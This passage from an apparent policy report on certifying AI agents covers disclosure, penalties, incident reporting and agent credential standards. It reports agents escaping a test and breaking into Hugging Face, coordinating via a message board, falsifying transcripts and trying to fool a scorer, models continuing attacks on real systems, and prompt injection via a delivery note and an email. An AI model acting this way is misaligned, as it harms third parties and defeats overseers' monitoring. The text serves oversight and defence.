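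The American texts allow a developer to redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what it removed, give a reason and keep the original for five years. The weakness is that the developer makes the initial decision about what counts as a secret. For the refund agent, the certifier could read the redacted parts and confirm that none of them would change a careful buyer's decision.

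Disclosure is harder to decide when the information could help attackers. If the record revealed that hidden text in a delivery note could trigger a refund, fraudsters could try it the same day. The $200 limit is less sensitive because a fraudster could discover it with a few emails. A practical test for disclosure is whether readers can use the information to protect themselves before criminals can use it to cause harm.

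Even if a vendor tells only deployers about an unfixed flaw, the information is likely to leak. If it tells 1,000 shops and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. The vendor should therefore tell the shops what to do, such as turning off the delivery lookup, and give the details of the attack only to the certifier. The vendor can publish those details once it has fixed the flaw. It should also have a deadline, perhaps 90 days, so that it can't put off the fix indefinitely.

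In this system of tiered access, each audience gets the detail it can use. The public sees the record, the shop gets instructions it can act on, and the certifier can read everything. A regulator may need details from many companies to spot a danger they share. New York's office may pass its confidential reports to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states.

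Companies may label anything embarrassing as confidential, so a good rule would make information public by default and require a written reason for each exception.

### Paperwork nobody reads

A small shop may never open the record, and many documents of this kind go unread. A vendor that spends time on forms also has less time to fix its agent. If each weekly update takes half an hour to write up, that is 26 hours a year. This is manageable for a software company, but the total grows if every customer and state wants a different form.

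Not every shop has to read the record to get most of the benefit, as long as insurers and large retailers do. Researchers can also read the records for everyone else, as Staufer and colleagues did for 30 agents. With a standard format, software could compare thousands of records and alert a shop when an entry it cares about changes.

The record can also be shorter for agents that can do little harm. Syed and colleagues sort uses of agents by the likely consequences of failure, from "low", where a person can easily check the result, to "critical", where the harm is irreversible. An agent that only drafts replies for a clerk to approve might need just a version number, a scope and a contact.

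Still, disclosure alone is poor protection. The $200 limit protects even a shop that has never read the record, whereas a warning about gift cards helps only if the shop reads it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That seems right for frontier models, because nobody knows yet which detailed rules would work. But a spending limit is already known to work for refund agents, and a certifier can insist on one.

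### False statements and who checks them

The value of a disclosure depends on how likely someone is to catch a false one. The people compiling the index did not test any agents, so a developer could easily have misled them. California and New York don't require anyone to verify a transparency report before publication either. Under the draft federal act, the licensed auditors would check whether large developers comply with section 111, including its ban on false statements.

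All three American texts prohibit false statements about catastrophic risk, but section 111 covers only statements in the transparency report that the developer knows to be inaccurate. Suppose a developer reports, without checking, that its model resists 98% of attacks, when the true figure is 80%. California and New York could treat this as a violation, since they excuse a false statement only if it was both honest and reasonable. Under section 111, the developer could argue that it didn't know the figure was wrong.

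The exception for honest and reasonable mistakes matters because a developer that risked a fine for every wrong number would publish as few numbers as possible.

| Law | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
| --- | --- |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Section 111 | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately |
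| EU AI Act | For misleading an authority or notified body, 7.5 million euros or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower) |

On their own, the state fines are too small to deter a large developer. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $42 million a month. If hiding a bad test result let it release a model a month earlier, it could gain more than the $3 million fine, even if it were certain to pay it. New York's penalties for false statements also apply only to large developers, although smaller ones must follow the same rule about catastrophic risk. The act gives private citizens no right to sue.

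Daily fines change this calculation. If a false report stayed online for a year and a court imposed a fine for each day, the maximum total under section 111 would be $365 million. Honest reporting would then be more profitable if the chance of being caught exceeded about 12%.

None of these penalties apply to the refund agent's vendor, though general laws against fraud and deceptive advertising still do. The shop can add a penalty of its own by making the record part of the contract. A false entry would then be a breach, and the shop could claim its losses even though the certificate doesn't entitle it to compensation.

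The certifier can check the record with little work by choosing a few lines at random each quarter and asking for the evidence behind them. If one of the 18 lines is false and the certifier checks three each quarter, it has about a 52% chance of finding it within a year. The certifier should also check the results in use every time, because that figure comes from the shop's own count and changes most often.

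## Reporting and investigating incidents

The refund agent's public record has a line for incidents. An entry of "none reported" is good news only if someone would have noticed an incident and had a reason to report it. An incident is an event where an agent causes harm or breaches its limits, while a near miss could have caused harm but didn't. Brinsa describes a near miss by an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, whose job was to try out example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, the agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. A spam filter caught the tip before investigators saw it.

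### The path of a report

Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in a delivery note, and the refund agent sends $150 to the wrong person. A report would go through seven steps:

1. Detection: the real customer complains that no refund arrived, and a clerk looks up the payment.
2. Deciding that it counts: the clerk checks a written list, which includes any payment to the wrong person.
3. First notice: the shop tells the vendor and the certifier the same day, giving the time, the amount and the agent's version.
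4. Investigation: the vendor finds the delivery note in the logs and reruns the conversation to see whether the agent makes the same mistake again.
5. Correction: the vendor turns off the delivery lookup and works on a fix.
6. Sharing the lesson: the vendor warns its other customers, and the certifier adds the attack to its tests for all refund agents.
7. Effect on the certificate: the certifier works out which part of the safety case failed and may suspend part of the scope until the fix passes a retest.

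Deciding whether an event counts as an incident should require as little judgment as possible, because the person deciding may have caused the problem or may have to stop work that a manager wants finished. The certifier should also avoid punishing vendors for reporting near misses. If every near miss led to a suspension, vendors would stop looking for them.

### The records an investigator needs

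*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from fields such as aviation to look for three kinds of cause. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent received. "Cognitive errors" are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting, though the term doesn't imply that an agent thinks like a person.

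The wrong refund has a cause of each kind. The scaffolding didn't filter the delivery note, a fraudster had planted text in it, and the agent treated that text as an instruction from the shop. An investigator who found only the planted text might block that fraudster but leave the agent vulnerable to others.

| Record | What it contains | What it could reveal about the refund |
| --- | --- | --- |
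| Activity logs | Instructions, messages, the model's written reasoning, outputs and tool calls, with times | The agent read the delivery note just before it made the payment |
| System documentation and access | The exact version, its settings, a change log and a way to run it again | The mistake first appeared after last week's update |
| Tool information | What each tool can do, its permissions, its errors and its state before and after | The delivery lookup passed on text from strangers without marking it as such |

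Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the exact model version, basic facts about the tools and redacted logs. Companies should keep the complete logs and hand them to investigators on request. After a severe incident, investigators may also need to run the same version of the model.

Public information often lacks the detail needed to investigate an incident. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public advisories left out why the agent had complied, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the fix dealt with the cause.

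Logs also have to be kept long enough. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the company to store nothing. If a shopper disputes a refund after three months, logs kept for only 30 days will already be gone. The refund agent's certifier could require six months of logs, with access limited because they contain customers' addresses.

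The agent must not be able to edit its own log. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the Hugging Face incident, found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the falsification it found was small in scale, but an investigator who relied on those passages would have got the facts wrong.

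### Deadlines and penalties

The table compares the main legal duties to report incidents.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | Set by member states; up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover for having no reporting procedure | In practice, starts in December 2027 |
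| EU code of practice, models with systemic risk | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity breaches; 10 for a death; 15 for other harms | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None in the code; up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover for breaching the Act | Voluntary, but the Act's own duty to report is in force |
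| SB 53 (California) | Injury or death from tampering with or theft of model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some kinds of deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | In force |
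| RAISE Act (New York) | The same as SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, an authority such as the police | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of model weights; failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures; loss of control | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation; for the 24-hour notice, law enforcement | $1 million per violation per day | Discussion draft |

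The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets specific deadlines. Signatories must also send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Deployers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents too. For example, an employer that finds its recruitment agent has been illegally rejecting older applicants must tell the vendor immediately, then the authorities.

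The draft from the U.S. House of Representatives has the broadest reporting triggers, because a developer may have to report before anyone is harmed. But it sets no minimum size for a failure of risk-mitigation measures. If a model handles a billion messages a day and one in a million gets past its safeguards, the developer could have to file 1,000 reports a day. Regulations would have to set a threshold or allow developers to report small failures in batches.

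None of these rules covers the $150 refund. The shop's contract and the certificate would have to create the duty to report it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

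| Date | What happened | Who found out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet from runs that should have prevented it, and left messages for one another | An internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop | OpenAI's responders |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal server | OpenAI's responders; the software's maker learned of the flaw the next day |
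| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI found stolen passwords that matched the ones Hugging Face had replaced | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |

OpenAI detected suspicious activity two weeks before the break-in, but missed its best chance to prevent the break-in when deciding how to respond. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the agents' message board or how much it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

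Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies didn't realise until three days later that they were investigating the same event.

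The attack took place mostly over a weekend. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said that a serious alert would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It also reported the incident to law enforcement.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the June alert also reached staff, so the rule about pausing probably matters more than faster alerts.

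### Which reporting duties applied?

California did not require a report. An official from the state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, Mission Local reported.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the new Illinois law define a reportable incident identically. Three of the four triggers require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires that the model used deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

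When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR reported in August that agents had researched ways to falsify their transcripts and fool the automated scorer, which strengthened the case for deception. But it can take weeks of investigation to establish deception, and longer to agree on whether it increases catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports are supposed to produce this information, so a duty to report shouldn't depend on having it already.

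The EU code of practice fits the incident better because it covers cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI has signed the code, and one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was commercially available. A first report would probably have been due by 25 July, five days after OpenAI made the connection. The other model, which did most of the hacking, was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. An incident involving only that model might have fallen outside the European rules, which focus on models that companies put on the market.

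The draft federal act would almost certainly have applied, since the agents escaped OpenAI's control. It would also have covered an internal model of this size. If its 15-day reporting period had started on 5 July, when staff found the compromised server, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. New York's definition probably doesn't cover the event, but if it did, the 72-hour deadline counted from the same date would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the attack began.

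A better law would combine the draft's broad triggers with New York's deadline, and accept a first notice of a few lines. This still might not have prevented the attack, because officials would have had only three days to spot a danger that OpenAI's responders had missed. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI now wants a stronger SB 53.

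### Anthropic's two explanations

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July and turned up three incidents by the next day. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed the intrusion, although the earliest of these cases dated from April. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August.

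These incidents did not trigger SB 53 either, according to Mission Local. Anthropic's first report would probably have been due on 29 July under the EU code and on 8 August under the draft federal act. None of the rules in the table requires a developer to tell the victim, though data-breach laws sometimes do. This omission is serious because a victim who is told can start repairs at once, while a regulator may take weeks to read the report.

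In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompts had stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In their written reasoning, the models often described real systems as simulated. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest model stopped when it realised its target was real.

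On 9 September, Anthropic reversed this interpretation. Its researchers had restarted the models from different points in the transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence the models saw. The newest model continued the attack in most of these reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

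If a misconfigured network caused the incident, the certifier could check only the network, but if the model tends to act recklessly, the certifier also has to reconsider its evidence for every agent that runs on that model. Even an honest developer therefore has an interest in attributing the incident to the network. The first notice should describe what happened and leave the cause for a later report.

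Anthropic was still right to publish quickly. The victims needed to know in July, and waiting for the full analysis would have left them uninformed for six more weeks.

### Incident databases

Public databases can preserve early mistakes. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry dated 1 September in its incident monitor, attributes the incidents to misconfigured test environments. A certifier relying on this entry would get an explanation that Anthropic later abandoned. Databases should therefore link each entry to later corrections.

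The AI Incident Database lists the Hugging Face case as incident 1604 and links it to 12 public reports. Ezell and colleagues point out that such databases depend on news articles and voluntary submissions, so they lack the logs and system details needed to identify causes. The databases can help researchers see which industries have problems and what kinds of harm occur, but researchers can't calculate a failure rate from them because nobody knows how many incidents are missing or how often people used the agents.

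Certifiers could publish what they learn from incidents across many vendors. A firm that certifies 100 refund agents sees confidential logs from all of them, and could report the causes of wrong payments without naming the vendors. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) notes that most jurisdictions still have no standard categories for AI incidents. Certifiers would first have to agree on some, so that two firms don't record the same kind of incident differently, one as a "planted instruction" and the other as a "tool error".

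### Near misses in aviation

American aviation has separate systems for accidents and near misses. Airlines must report accidents immediately to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report near misses confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976.

A crash near Washington in December 1974 showed the need for a system for sharing incident reports between airlines. A TWA crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at TWA.

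The FAA first tried to collect incident reports itself, but pilots didn't trust the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, now collects the reports and removes names before sharing them. The FAA waives the penalty for most unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. The system now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

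A similar system for AI agents could provide far more evidence than accident reports. Suppose a vendor's refund agents suffer three thefts a month across all its customers, while software limits block another 57 attempts. If attacks double, the vendor might see six thefts, but chance alone would produce six or more in about 8% of months even if attacks had not increased. Chance would almost never produce a jump from 57 blocked attempts to 114.

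A pilot who reports a mistake is usually an individual worried about a licence, whereas an AI developer is a company that may want to protect a product worth billions. Confidential reporting in AI would therefore probably work best for employees of developers, deployers and certifiers. California already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, according to a summary of the California Legislature's *SB 53*, but the law's definition of these incidents excludes most near misses.

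Incident reports also have to stop being confidential when someone else is at risk. NASA can warn pilots about a confusing instruction without naming the crew that misunderstood it. But a company whose systems an agent has broken into needs to know who was responsible, which passwords the agent took and whether the attack is over. The law should therefore require reports of harm to outsiders and reserve confidential reporting for events in which nobody was harmed.

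### Why incidents go unreported

Many incidents go unreported because nobody notices them. Suppose staff notice half of an agent's incidents, recognise half of those as reportable and report 80% of the ones they recognise. Only 20% of incidents reach the authorities. Reporting every recognised incident would raise this to 25%, but noticing 90% of incidents would raise it to 36%. Better monitoring can therefore increase reporting more than harsher penalties would.

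However, a model's written reasoning can mislead the monitors that read it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. A certifier should check that at least one alarm depends on what the agent does, such as contacting an unknown server, and not on how the agent explains it.

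Fear of liability also discourages developers from reporting incidents. If a developer expects a report to cost it $20 million in lawsuits and lost contracts, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation won't be enough to make it report, but the daily fines in the draft federal act might be.

The law can also reduce the risks of reporting. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Aviation law goes further and bars the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of a crash from lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue, but they must prove their case with other evidence. This would be a good rule for AI incidents too, provided victims could get the logs.

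Voluntary disclosure puts the most open companies at a disadvantage, because they attract the most questions. After Anthropic's July announcement, Representative Greg Casar asked the company for its logs and for the number of times in the past year that an internal model had acted outside its authorised container. Casar (2026) complained in a second letter that Anthropic had not released the logs or fully answered most of his questions. A general duty to report would put less open companies under the same scrutiny.

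### Who investigates

OpenAI invited METR and a researcher from the safety group Redwood to examine the Hugging Face incident. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and found that roughly 700 agents had joined the attack. Because there was so much material, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

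The investigation was valuable, but OpenAI set its limits. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May. It also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes, so METR couldn't determine whether managers should have acted sooner. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the work, although METR states that the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

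METR's investigators knew that a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders. They were unusually open about this pressure, acknowledging that it affected some decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right to enter wouldn't have this worry, because they wouldn't need an invitation.

Companies' own reports can leave out even more. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had Mythos 5 check one of its reports against internal documents. Anthropic published the review, which described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic had also completely redacted an incident that the review rated among the most informative.

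METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models and analyse their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Fully investigating every case would be too expensive, and someone other than the developer should choose which cases to investigate.

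The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a good template for investigating the most serious cases. It can demand evidence, and because it doesn't regulate airlines, it can criticise the regulator as well as the company. Manufacturers and airlines contribute expertise to its investigations, but the board decides on the cause. An equivalent body for AI would need the power to preserve logs and model versions immediately, since a developer might otherwise delete them or retrain the model.

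The vendor can investigate a single mistaken $150 refund and send its findings to the certifier, without involving a national board. If the same fault appears in several shops or the losses reach, say, $10,000, someone independent should take over. The agent's own certifier may be the wrong choice, because the investigation could reveal that its tests were poor. A second certifier, chosen by the scheme owner, would have less reason to hide that.

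## Interoperability standards that let others check a certificate

Agents may complete a transaction in seconds, too quickly for a person to look up an agent's certificate on a website, so the other party's software has to check it automatically. The certifier can issue a credential, a digitally signed statement about the agent that this software can check.

### A refund request from an unknown agent

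Suppose a customer, Ana, tells her shopping agent to return a coat for a $150 refund. The agent messages the shop, which has never dealt with it before. The shop needs to know who the agent acts for, what it may do and whether its certificate is still valid. Ordinary code should check all this before the shop's refund agent reads the message, since the message could contain planted instructions.

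The checks rely on digital signatures. A signer uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a signature for a piece of text. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed even one character of the text.

| Step | What happens | What it proves | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier | The shopping agent gives its unique name and signs a random number that the shop has just chosen | The sender holds the private key for that name | Someone may have stolen the key |
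| Signed credential | The agent presents its certificate, with the certifier's signature | The certifier issued this certificate for that name, and nobody has altered it | The certifier may have been careless, or the vendor may have changed the agent since |
| Proof of delegation | The agent presents a statement, signed through Ana's account, that it may return her orders until Friday | Ana's account gave this permission | A thief may have taken over the account |
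| Status check | The shop looks up whether the certifier has withdrawn the certificate or Ana has cancelled the permission | Neither had happened by the last update | The agent may have a fault that nobody has reported |
| Logged action | The shop records the request, the credentials and the payment, and sends a signed receipt | Both sides can later show what the agent asked for and what the shop paid | The payment may still be a mistake |

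The random number in the first step stops a thief from recording a signature from Ana's agent and replaying it later. The proof of delegation would also help against the impostor who got the shop to change a customer's email address, because the impostor would also need access to Ana's account with her identity provider.

None of these steps proves that the agent will behave well. An agent with valid credentials could still return the wrong coat or follow an instruction hidden on a web page. The signature shows who vouched for the agent, and the certifier's tests are the only evidence about its behaviour. The refund agent should therefore apply the same refund policy and spending limits to a certified agent as to anyone else.

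Ana's agent can run the same checks on the refund agent. The certificate would cover email support with refunds up to $200, and the delegation would come from the shop. Ana's agent could then confirm that it has reached the real shop before giving out her address.

### Proposals for identifiers and delegation

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one chat session. Two sessions with the same agent can behave differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID would contain a unique identifier and could link to certifications, documents about the system and past incidents. It would also link to any agents that the instance creates. If a scammer's agent started 50 others to make phone calls, investigators could trace them all to that agent.

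The paper considers three ways to misuse an agent's ID. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, which existing encryption prevents, or forge one in a trusted author's name, which signatures prevent. An attacker could also attach a genuine ID to a different agent. To prevent this, software can bind the ID to each of its own agent's outputs.

An ID that passes these checks may still carry outdated information. As Chan and colleagues note, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the model's system card, so a genuine ID could have linked to an outdated document. Similarly, the refund agent's vendor could update the agent without reporting the change and keep using the certified ID.

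For proof of delegation, South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend two standards that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to another, so that a calendar can read the user's flight times from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a way for a provider, such as Google, to confirm who the user is. The proposal uses three signed files, called tokens:

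- The user's ID token identifies Ana.
- The agent's ID token identifies the shopping agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- The delegation token, which Ana signs, authorises this agent to act for her. It should specify when the permission expires or where to check whether she has cancelled it.

The delegation token also contains references to the other two tokens, such as a hash (a short code computed from a token's contents), so a thief can't attach Ana's permission to another agent.

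A credential can prevent honest mistakes too. In an example from South and colleagues, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal and gains access to a patient's full records, including a video it can't process. The agent bases a diagnosis on the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the agent's credential had listed this limit, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

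South and colleagues also suggest that a model could translate Ana's instruction into precise rules, which she should approve before software enforces them.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a certificate could also state how an agent handles sensitive information, but warns that such claims could create a false sense of security if nobody can verify them.

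### The protocols and who governs them

Agents need common formats to exchange any of this. The table lists the main standards.

| Standard | What it does | Who governs it | Version | Field for safety certification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connects an agent to tools and data | Agentic AI Foundation | 28 July 2026 | The July update added none |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Lets agents find each other and hand over tasks | Agentic AI Foundation | 1.0, March 2026 | None, but an extension could add one |
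| OAuth | Gives one service limited access to another | Internet Engineering Task Force | 2.0, 2012 | None |
| OpenID Connect | Confirms who a user is | OpenID Foundation | 1.0, 2014 | None |
| Verifiable Credentials | Provides a format for signed statements about anyone or anything | World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | 2.0, May 2025 | None built in, but an issuer can define one |

The refund agent might look up orders through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created. The protocol's changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends, but doesn't require, that the agent's software identify itself with every request. A name in a request is weak evidence of identity because any attacker can copy it. The update also tightened the rules for OAuth, for example by forbidding software from reusing one authorisation server's credentials with another.

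Google launched A2A in April 2025 and soon donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. In August 2026 A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation also hosts. More than 150 organisations support A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), and it already connects Huawei's phone assistant to agents inside other apps.

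An A2A agent publishes an "agent card", a file at a fixed place on its website. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the card's fields, which include the agent's name, provider, version, skills and login requirements. The refund agent's vendor could write "certified" in the card's description. The card can carry a signature, but a vendor's signature would prove only that the vendor wrote the claim. The certifier would have to sign the certificate separately.

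The card can also include extensions. A certification scheme could define one that contains the certificate's number, scope and expiry date, and an address for checking its status. The vendor can mark an extension as required, but then agents that don't support it can't use the service. The scheme would do better to keep its extension optional until most agents support it.

A2A has two other limits for checking certificates. First, the card describes the agent that receives a request, so Ana's agent can read the refund agent's card, but the shop doesn't automatically get one from Ana's agent. Second, Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the protocol doesn't reveal the other agent's model, tools or memory, so the shop couldn't tell from the protocol alone whether Ana's agent had switched models since its certification.

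Agent cards may still be rare on the open web. The large cloud platforms support the format, but Lumar, a company that checks whether websites are ready for agents, reports in *A2A agent card* that no public publisher of the cards has been verifiably identified.

Shops may first encounter AI agents through payment systems. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes three recent protocols. Google's represents a customer's permission as a signed "mandate" tied to the details of a purchase, OpenAI and Stripe's standardises checkout, and Visa's confirms an agent's identity to merchants.

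The paper's own protocol stops simultaneous requests from together exceeding an agent's spending limit, which signatures don't do. Suppose the refund agent has paid out 9,800 dollars of its 10,000-dollar daily limit when two requests for 150 dollars each arrive at once. If the software checks both before recording either, it will approve both and exceed the limit by 100 dollars. The protocol prevents this by reserving the money for one request before checking the next.

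### NIST's initiative and Singapore's framework

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The initiative has three pillars, as set out in NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026):

1. Industry-led standards: NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines.
2. Community-led protocols: NIST looks for barriers that stop agents from working together, and the National Science Foundation funds the security of open-source protocols.
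3. Research: NIST studies how to authenticate agents and develops security evaluations that could help consumers compare them.

Work on identity began slightly earlier, on 5 February, when NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). In it, the centre proposed to demonstrate how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). One response, *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) by a group called The Box Commons, argued that agents should need a behavioural safety certificate before they may act in sensitive settings.

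NIST has since published a summary of the comments. According to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, it now releases material as it becomes ready. It has also started a series of blog posts, including Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026), on why agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

In October, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They include keeping evidence, coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. The document calls the centre behind the initiative, formerly CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

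NIST still does not seem to have published a format for safety certificates. Its guidance isn't binding, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) points out that it often influences what large buyers and financial supervisors expect. If NIST did publish a format, a vendor that wanted to sell to banks would probably have to adopt it.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The non-binding framework advises companies to limit an agent's powers from the start, make people accountable for it, use technical controls throughout its life and help users act responsibly. According to *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026), the framework calls for each agent to have a verifiable digital identity and for a record of which agent acted on whose authority.

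To follow this advice, the shop would give the refund agent its own account instead of letting it share one with staff. The log would then show whether a clerk or the agent made a payment. This helps after something goes wrong, but it doesn't make the agent less likely to pay the wrong person.

### How quickly a withdrawal takes effect

Copies of a certificate, whether paper or digital, remain after the certifier withdraws it. If a digital credential is valid for 24 hours and shops check only its expiry date, they can keep accepting it for up to a day after withdrawal, or 12 hours on average if withdrawals happen at random times.

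Suppose a popular shopping agent sends shops 1,000 refund requests a day. Its certifier discovers that the agent has started claiming refunds for goods customers kept, and withdraws the certificate. The table shows how many more requests shops could accept by relying on the withdrawn certificate.

| How shops check the certificate | Longest delay | Requests in that time | Work per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
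| Credential valid for 30 days | 30 days | 30,000 | 1 new credential |
| Credential valid for 24 hours | 24 hours | 1,000 | 30 new credentials |
| Credential valid for 1 hour | 1 hour | About 42 | 720 new credentials |
| Credential valid for 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 or 4 | 8,640 new credentials |
| Live check with the certifier at each request | Seconds | Almost none | 30,000 checks |

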